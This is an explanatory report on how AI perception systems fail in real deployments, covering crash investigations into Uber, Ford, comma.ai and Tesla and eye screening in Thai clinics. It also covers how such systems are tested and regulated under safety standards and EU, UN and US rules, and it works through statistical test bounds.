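| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
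| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't use her steady movement across the road to predict her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

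The car had enough time to stop, even though Uber limited how hard automatic braking could be, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres, and the car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. By the time the system identified the danger, the car was too close to stop. The system then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies to avoid reacting to false alarms.

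The crash is weak evidence about image networks, because the classifications came from radar and lidar. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. Image classifiers can be just as inconsistent from one video frame to the next, but a system that kept its tracking history might have coped with the changing labels.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and could probably have avoided the crash or lessened the impact if she had been attentive. Uber's poor safety practices contributed, and the company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This suggests that Uber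 fixed the fault in this case, but doesn't show that the new software would handle other unfamiliar situations.

### Stopped vehicles on fast roads

Cameras played a clearer part in one of two crashes in early 2024. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes, in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. Both drivers were responsible for watching the road.

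In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was travelling at 72 miles per hour, and its camera system did not detect a threat. The software that combines camera and radar data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 13 metres away, but the detection's confidence was too low to trigger braking. The NTSB thinks this late detection probably came from the radar.

Even an earlier detection might not have slowed the car. Ford had programmed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 miles per hour. This planning rule compensated for a weakness in perception, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for vehicles. If a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and mistakes 0.1 percent of them for vehicles, it will brake needlessly ten times for each time it brakes correctly.

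The NTSB again gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, and the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen. The NTSB also listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored camera images and system data did not record that crash, so investigators could not establish whether the camera had missed the vehicle or the software had ignored it.

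A similar pattern led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an inquiry into comma.ai on 21 September 2026. The company sells a device that runs its open-source software, openpilot, to add driver assistance to ordinary cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that cars fitted with the device had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane five times, killing three people and injuring 11 others. Anderson (2026), in *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*, gives 14 injuries, counting the three deaths.

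Lambert quotes NHTSA's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles", which could mean a failure of either perception or planning. The inquiry covers about 30,000 devices, which work with more than 325 car models, according to Anderson. Comma.ai reported that the device in one fatal crash appeared to be running third-party code. Five similar crashes justify an investigation, but they do not yet show that the vision model was at fault.

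Several other inquiries from 2026 concern how cars behave, and none has found that a car failed to detect something. When a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school, NHTSA asked whether the car had been cautious enough. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis were speeding. NHTSA began investigating Avride, another self-driving car developer, partly because its cars had failed to slow for vehicles ahead, but the recall report Avride then filed, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), attributes the defect to unsafe sideways manoeuvres and does not mention detection.

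### Glare, fog and dust

The inquiry closest to the laboratory work on corrupted images concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It also added software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which it published in March, identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

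According to these findings, the system missed a vehicle and also failed to detect that its perception was impaired. The second failure matters because a driver who gets no warning has less reason to take over. Laboratory benchmarks such as KITTI-C measure how much fog or snow increases a depth network's error, but not whether the network can detect that its output has become unreliable.

Tesla told NHTSA that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare, but in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars used it.

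The inquiry covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and is now an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the stage that typically precedes a recall. On 2 July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers could show how much of the problem comes from relying on cameras alone. The nine crashes can't show this, because there is no comparison with similar cars that have radar, or with people driving in the same fog.

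### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Medical systems can fail less visibly, by rejecting images that fall below their quality standards. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system checked the images for damage that can lead to blindness. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21 percent) as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken to help get a clear photograph.

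Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, and NHTSA faults Tesla's system for not doing this in fog. But patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, sometimes far away, even if their eyes were healthy. A test on stored images of good quality would not have revealed this problem.

A later prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,940 patients in routine screening at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists who reviewed the images. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of patients without such disease. These results are consistent with the earlier study, since a system can grade clear images well and still reject many photographs taken in a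 busy clinic.

### Looking for real attackers

None of the failures described above involved an attacker. Published lists of attacks on machine learning include fewer real attacks than their titles suggest. Most of the "notable attack incidents" listed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) are demonstrations by researchers, including one against image classifiers for self-driving cars. According to the survey, such attacks had not yet caused widespread financial loss.

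*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed reported real-world adversarial attacks, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. It counted a case as real only if someone acted maliciously against an organisation outside academia, and many cases did not qualify. In some, researchers tested a live product without meaning harm. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted, or ordinary security measures would largely have prevented it.

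Few studies have looked for attacks in the inputs that a working system receives. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) cites one that examined a deployed detector of phishing web pages. That study found small traces of inputs designed to evade the detector, but none that used a published attack method. This is consistent with the warning in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that real attacks may not resemble the sophisticated methods that researchers study. Phishing pages are a better place to look for attacks than road signs, because criminals profit directly from getting past the detector.

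None of these sources documents a case in which someone harmed people by maliciously using an adversarial image against a deployed vision system. This is moderate evidence that such attacks have not been common or highly damaging, but weak evidence that they have never happened. If an altered sign caused a crash, investigators might record only that the car had missed the sign, and a company that discovered an attack on its face-recognition software might not disclose it. If there had been 1,000 attacks, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being recognised and reported, there would still be a 37 percent chance of finding no reports.

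### Missing crashes and missing miles

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. A carmaker that collects less data can appear safer in these reports. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total, while nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB thinks differences between the systems are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB investigators after about a month.

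Tesla's count may be incomplete too, because NHTSA found that limits in the company's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Public data can also leave out individual crashes or their causes. Lambert could find only four of the five comma.ai reports in the public files. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes.

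Even a complete list of crashes would not give a failure rate without a denominator, such as the number of miles FSD has driven in fog. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by month, driving mode and model, but not by weather. Crash reports also omit most occasions when the system missed something and an attentive driver braked in time. This is one reason distracted drivers appear so often in these investigations, and it means the reports cannot show how often perception fails.

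Old crashes are a poor guide to how current cars behave because the software changes, though an update does not always solve the problem. Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025 to stop them from passing school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came afterward. The agency has not named a cause, so the cars may have failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and driven on.

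### Low averages with a weak spot

Driverless fleets nevertheless have good overall safety figures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reports that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected of human drivers over the same distance, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo researchers led the study. The cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, so the results measure the safety of the whole driving system and are weak evidence about its image networks.

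The evidence for driver assistance is less favourable. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared cars from two manufacturers with and without partial automation. Cars that could steer and control their own speed did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking.

Like average accuracy, an average crash rate can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. If a fleet drives 100 million miles and only 1 million of them are in fog, a much higher crash rate in fog may barely change the average.

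| | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles | Human crashes | Fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, 99 million miles | 3 | 0.5 | 297 | 49.5 |
| Fog, 1 million miles | 6 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| All weather | 3.03 | 0.70 | 303 | 69.5 |

The fleet has 77 percent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but in fog it crashes more than three times as often as they do. A city deciding whether to allow the fleet would care most about the total, while someone deciding whether to let it drive on a foggy morning would need the figure for fog. If the operator keeps its cars parked in fog, the total improves further, but the fleet's record then contains no evidence about how the cars would perform in fog.

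## How perception systems are assessed before deployment

Developers have to decide whether a car is ready to drive in fog before they have data on how often it crashes in fog. They base this decision on tests and on an argument that the tests cover enough of the conditions the car will encounter.

### From operating conditions to a safety case

The developer of a driverless shuttle that uses a camera to judge the distance to vehicles ahead first states the shuttle's operational design domain. This might be city streets by day or under street lamps, at up to 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), in dry weather or rain but not in snow. The domain determines what the tests must cover and when the shuttle must stop driving.

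The developer then lists triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For example, a depth network may detect obstacles partly by the dark shadow beneath them, as MonoDepth did. This weakness is harmless until the shuttle meets an obstacle without that shadow, such as a fridge that has fallen off a lorry. Engineers look for such conditions by analysing the design, reading crash reports and test driving.

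The next step is to set acceptance criteria, which state how rare each kind of failure must be. The developer should set them before seeing any results, and should derive the limits for each component from the limits for the whole vehicle. For example, the developer can use the permitted rate of collisions to set a permitted rate of late braking, and use that to set the permitted error in depth estimates.

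Testing by slice means reporting results separately for categories such as night, rain and pedestrians, so that a good average doesn't hide poor performance in one of them. Simulation covers situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Track tests check the real sensors and brakes, and whether the simulator was accurate. Road trials can reveal conditions that were missing from the test plan.

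Finally, the developer writes a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the shuttle will stop for parked vehicles in rain. The argument would be that the brakes allow for a depth error of 10 percent and that larger errors are rare, and the evidence would be a set of test drives in rain. A reviewer can challenge each part, for instance by pointing out that every drive was on the same street.

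### What the standards require of a vision component

Four technical standards bear on this work. All are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip, but a vision network that misses a pale trailer may be working as designed. ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a vision component, the developer has to find the conditions that trigger these weaknesses, test the system under them, improve it or restrict its use, and then look for hazardous scenarios not yet identified. Nobody can show that this search is complete, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

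*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is more specific to machine learning. It concerns unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or errors in AI components. It covers training data, design measures, metrics and thresholds, and safety requirements for these components. It does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it contains no required test for a depth network.

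UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product must address, including perception, machine learning and the operational design domain. Its long lists of things that can go wrong help developers notice gaps. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and continued measurement after deployment to check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. It does not set a pass mark for perception or a minimum number of test miles.

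ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Its second part, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to make and check a claim of robustness, and is the standard closest to the research on certified robustness. The developer still has to decide how much robustness the product needs.

### Binding rules and advice

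The table shows how the main rules stood in December 2026.

| Rule or document | Applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, amended in March 2026 | Driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in car parks | Binding |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Not yet in force; will bind the countries that apply it |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems | A template that binds nobody until a country writes it into its own law |
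| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly on vehicles |
| US vehicle safety law | All new vehicles | Binding, but with no federal standard specifically for automated driving |
| US guidance on AI medical devices | Manufacturers seeking permission to sell | Advice |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the most detailed requirements. Manufacturers must address hazards including missed detections, fog and glare. The vehicle must detect when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain, including limits on rain, snow, fog and light level, and then stop safely. On urban and rural roads, at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour.

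The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria. The criterion suggested in a footnote is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, but the manufacturer may use other measures. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The fleet in the last section's example, with few crashes overall but many in fog, would meet the overall requirement and fail the one for fog. Authorities review the manufacturer's documents, make spot checks, and run tests on a track and in traffic. Simulation can't replace the prescribed physical tests.

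*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds obstacle tests for automated parking. The tester places the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve, in a parking space and at the top of a ramp, and the car must stop each time. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Whether the tests cover a crawling toddler therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer declares. The regulation also lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of self-parking vehicle.

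In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for automated driving systems in two matching texts (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Both require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a UN session report (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

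The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. It does not cover driver assistance, so it would not apply to the Ford, Tesla and comma.ai systems in the crash inquiries, which leave a human driver responsible for watching the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance in countries that apply it, but the United States is not one of them.

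American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, though it can investigate defects and order recalls. Inside Global Tech reported that, as of May 2026, there was no federal safety rule for automated driving, so manufacturers had no federal perception test to certify against. Some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country chooses whether to incorporate the UN template through its own procedures.

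### The AI Act and medical devices

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 15*), but sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and benchmarks that would make them measurable.

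The article was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it because the supporting standards were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems, including some biometric ones, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

The Act treats vehicles differently because it lists vehicle approval law in Section B of its first annex. Machinery moved to the same section in 2026, and Cooley explains that most of the high-risk provisions therefore no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for these products, under articles summarised in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 alone therefore does not require carmakers to do adversarial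 testing, but a future amendment to the driverless-vehicle regulation could.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health software as medical devices, which usually need its permission before sale. Congress exempted certain software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). A system that reads retinal photographs therefore doesn't qualify for this exemption.

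The advice on how to test such a system is less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has an appendix on validating performance, is a draft labeled "nonbinding" and "not for implementation". In *AI as health care*, Hogan Lovells interprets the guidance to mean that manufacturers should validate performance across representative populations and watch for drift, a gradual change in data or performance after release. The FDA's guidance on updates is final. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes how a manufacturer can have a plan for future changes reviewed in advance and then make those changes without a new application each time.

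### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the shuttle stops correctly in 300 independent approaches to a parked van in rain, its failure rate there is at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 474 approaches to support the same claim. The approximation is inaccurate for very few trials. Each attack was run three times on each production car, and three runs without a failure give an exact bound of 63 percent.

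Demonstrating the Commission's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour this way would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for a thousand shuttles driving ten hours a day. Their software would change many times in that period, and hours driven on an old version count only if the developer can show that the changes did no harm. Developers cannot complete this much road testing before launch, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as component tests, simulation and near misses.

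The bound also applies only to the conditions in the sample. If 1 percent of those 30 million hours were foggy, the record would contain 300,000 hours of fog, and the bound for fog would be 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. If none were snowy, there would be no bound for snow. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred approaches to the same van on the same wet afternoon may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent trials.

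### From a depth error to a collision

To set a limit on depth error, the developer has to work out what an error does to the vehicle. Suppose the shuttle travels at v = 20 metres per second, takes t = 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at a = 6 metres per second squared, the rate that the Commission's regulation assumes for vehicles with belted passengers. It needs

D = v·t + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

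to stop. If it waits until the last moment and its depth estimates are right, it just stops in time.

Now let the depth network overestimate every distance by 20 percent. The shuttle measures 43.3 metres when the van is really 43.3/1.2, or 36.1 metres, away. It covers 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 26.1 metres for braking. Its speed on reaching the van is

√( v² − 2a × 26.1 ) = √( 400 − 313 ) ≈ 9.3 metres per second

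or about 34 kilometres per hour. For a relative overestimate e, the general result is

impact speed = √( 2aD · e/(1 + e) )

Because of the square root, impact speed falls more slowly than the error does. An overestimate of 5 percent still leads to an impact at 5 metres per second, more than half the speed caused by an overestimate of 20 percent. Checking the distance again on the way doesn't help if every estimate is too long by the same proportion.

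The shuttle can avoid this collision by braking earlier. If it starts to brake at a measured distance of 52 metres, it can stop in time even when the estimate is 20 percent too long. It then brakes almost 9 metres too soon when the estimate is right, and at a true distance of 65 metres when the estimate is 20 percent too short. A developer can balance accuracy against this margin, but needs to know the errors in metres to do so. AbsRel treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although only overestimates cause this collision.

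### Which research ideas reached practice

Regulators have adopted subgroup testing more widely than other evaluation methods from research. The requirement that a driverless vehicle must not add risk in any safety-relevant scenario is a legal form of judging a system by its worst-performing group, and the FDA's advice on representative populations applies the same reasoning to patients. Neither helps with groups that nobody has identified.

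The European Commission's 2022 regulation names conditions found in corruption suites, such as fog, rain and glare, but it doesn't set severity levels like the five in ImageNet-C. The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain, including how thick the fog may get. This flexibility makes sense because artificial fog at "severity three" doesn't correspond to any particular visibility on a road, but it makes two manufacturers' results hard to compare.

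The EU requires a narrow form of out-of-domain detection, in which a driverless vehicle must detect when it leaves its declared operating conditions. A rain sensor and a clock can do part of that job. Researchers usually use the term for a harder task, in which a network must detect any input that is unlike its training data. A hole painted on a dry road at noon could be such an input, even though the vehicle is still within its declared weather limits.

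The AI Act mentions adversarial testing, but vehicle approval rules barely address it. The 2022 regulation requires protection from unauthorised access, which does not cover a sticker on a stop sign because the sticker gives no access to the car. Manufacturers must also analyse hazards that include cybersecurity threats and intentional tampering with the driving system, which a strict authority might interpret broadly enough to include altered signs. Neither law bases approval on an AutoAttack score or a certified radius. That may be reasonable for cars, because those tests assume an attacker who can edit pixel values, but the laws do not prescribe a physical test instead.

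Experiments on which visual cues a network uses have had the least influence on pre-deployment tests. Several parking tests come closest, by placing an obstacle on or just beyond a ramp, where the flat-road formula no longer gives the correct distance from an object's vertical position in the image. A depth network that relied on that cue could misjudge the obstacle's distance, though the tests probably weren't designed to check for this.

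### A sample test plan for a depth component

The plan below is for the shuttle's depth network. It assumes the vehicle brakes early enough to tolerate distance overestimates of up to 10 percent. An approach therefore counts as a failure if the network misses the obstacle, or if it overestimates the distance by more than 10 percent when the vehicle has to start braking.

| Test | Method | Question it answers |
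|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | New drives on known streets, scored in metres with no fitting of scale | Are the distances right when nothing has changed? |
| Slices | The same score for each kind of object, distance, light level and weather | Does a good average hide a dangerous case? |
| New places and cameras | Streets, towns and camera units absent from training | Did the network learn the test streets or one camera's quirks? |
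| Degraded images | Noise, blur, compression and dirt at rising strength, and real rain and glare | How bad can the picture get before the error exceeds 10 percent? |
| Camera position | Tilt and roll of up to two degrees, a heavy load in the back, ramps | Does the network depend on an exact mounting or a flat road? |
| Missing cues | Obstacles without shadows, unfamiliar objects, cars of unusual size | Can it detect an obstacle that lacks the usual signs? |
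| Illusions | Street paintings, posters, mirrors and glass | Does it report the first surface that the shuttle would hit? |
| Deliberate attacks | Digital attacks aimed at one vehicle's distance, then printed patches filmed from a moving car | Can someone make a parked van look farther away? |
| Self-monitoring | All the conditions above, recording when the network reports low confidence | Does the warning come before the error becomes dangerous? |
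| Whole vehicle | Simulation, then soft targets on a track | Does the shuttle stop? |
| Supervised road trial | Normal routes with a safety driver and a laser scanner to check distances | Which conditions did the list leave out? |

For the conditions that matter most, 300 independent approaches without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 percent. If there are twelve such conditions, however, requiring zero failures in all of them would usually reject even a network with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit. That network has a 74 percent chance of passing one test but only a 3 percent chance of passing all twelve. The plan should therefore state in advance how many failures it allows in a larger sample. Otherwise developers will be tempted to rerun the tests until they pass, which would invalidate the bound.

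Testers choose the inputs for the attack and illusion tests to cause failure, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the shuttle will fail in ordinary use. The digital attack comes first because it takes few resources. If a strong attack with full access to the pixels can't change the estimated distance to the van by 10 percent, testers can spend less effort on printed patches.

### Testing parts and testing the whole

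The case for component tests is their low cost and precision. A computer can run a depth network on a million images overnight, and if the error jumps at two degrees of tilt, engineers know what to fix. When a shuttle hits a target on a test track, by contrast, the fault could lie in perception, tracking, planning or braking. A vehicle can also pass a whole-vehicle test by luck, since avoiding a target on a street with good light and strong shadows gives little information about the network's weaknesses.

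The opposing argument is that an error in a perception output, such as a depth map, causes harm only through what the vehicle does. An error may be harmless because the vehicle remembers what it detected earlier, as most of the production cars did with signs. A component with good scores may also be part of a system that makes poor use of its output. Uber's car in Tempe detected the pedestrian early enough to stop but still hit her, and a test of detection alone would have counted that detection as a success.

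Part of the disagreement comes from scoring components by frame. Suppose two networks each miss pedestrians in 1 percent of video frames. The first misses isolated frames at random, and tracking easily fills these gaps. The second detects 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame but never detects the remaining one. The two networks get the same frame score, but only the second would cause the vehicle to hit someone. Scoring by approach, as in the plan above, brings the component test much closer to measuring what the vehicle needs.

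The EU and UN rules mainly assess the whole vehicle, where harm occurs and which an authority can test without seeing the manufacturer's network. But an authority can run only enough track tests to catch common failures, because n independent tests without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It relies on the manufacturer's component tests for rarer failures, so it needs staff who can judge how strong those tests are.

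### When a second sensor helps

A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, so a painted hole or a patch designed for a camera network should not fool it in the same way. Radar works in fog that a camera cannot see through. Redundant sensors are therefore useful, especially if they are of different types, because a second camera feeding the same network would often make the same mistake. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists redundancy and diversity as possible design choices but does not require either.

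How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of stopped vehicles and each mistake 0.1 percent of signs and bridges for vehicles, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Stopped vehicles missed | False alarms at signs and bridges |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% |
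| Both sensors must agree | 2% | 0.0001% |

Because signs and bridges far outnumber stopped vehicles, designers are strongly tempted to require sensors to agree. A car built that way misses more stopped vehicles than it would with one sensor.

The table's weak point is its assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors detects every stopped vehicle in clear air but misses half of them in heavy spray, and that 1 percent of driving takes place in spray. Each sensor then misses 0.5 percent of stopped vehicles overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.0025 percent. But even if their misses within spray are independent, both sensors miss a quarter of the stopped vehicles there, so the true joint rate is 0.25 percent, a hundred times higher.

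Relying on cameras alone makes the vehicle cheaper and avoids the problem of sensors that disagree. But no other type of sensor can compensate for a shared weakness in the cameras or their network, so the safety case depends more on the component tests. A developer who adds a second sensor can set less demanding requirements for each one, but only after recording how often both fail on the same approach, separately for each condition.
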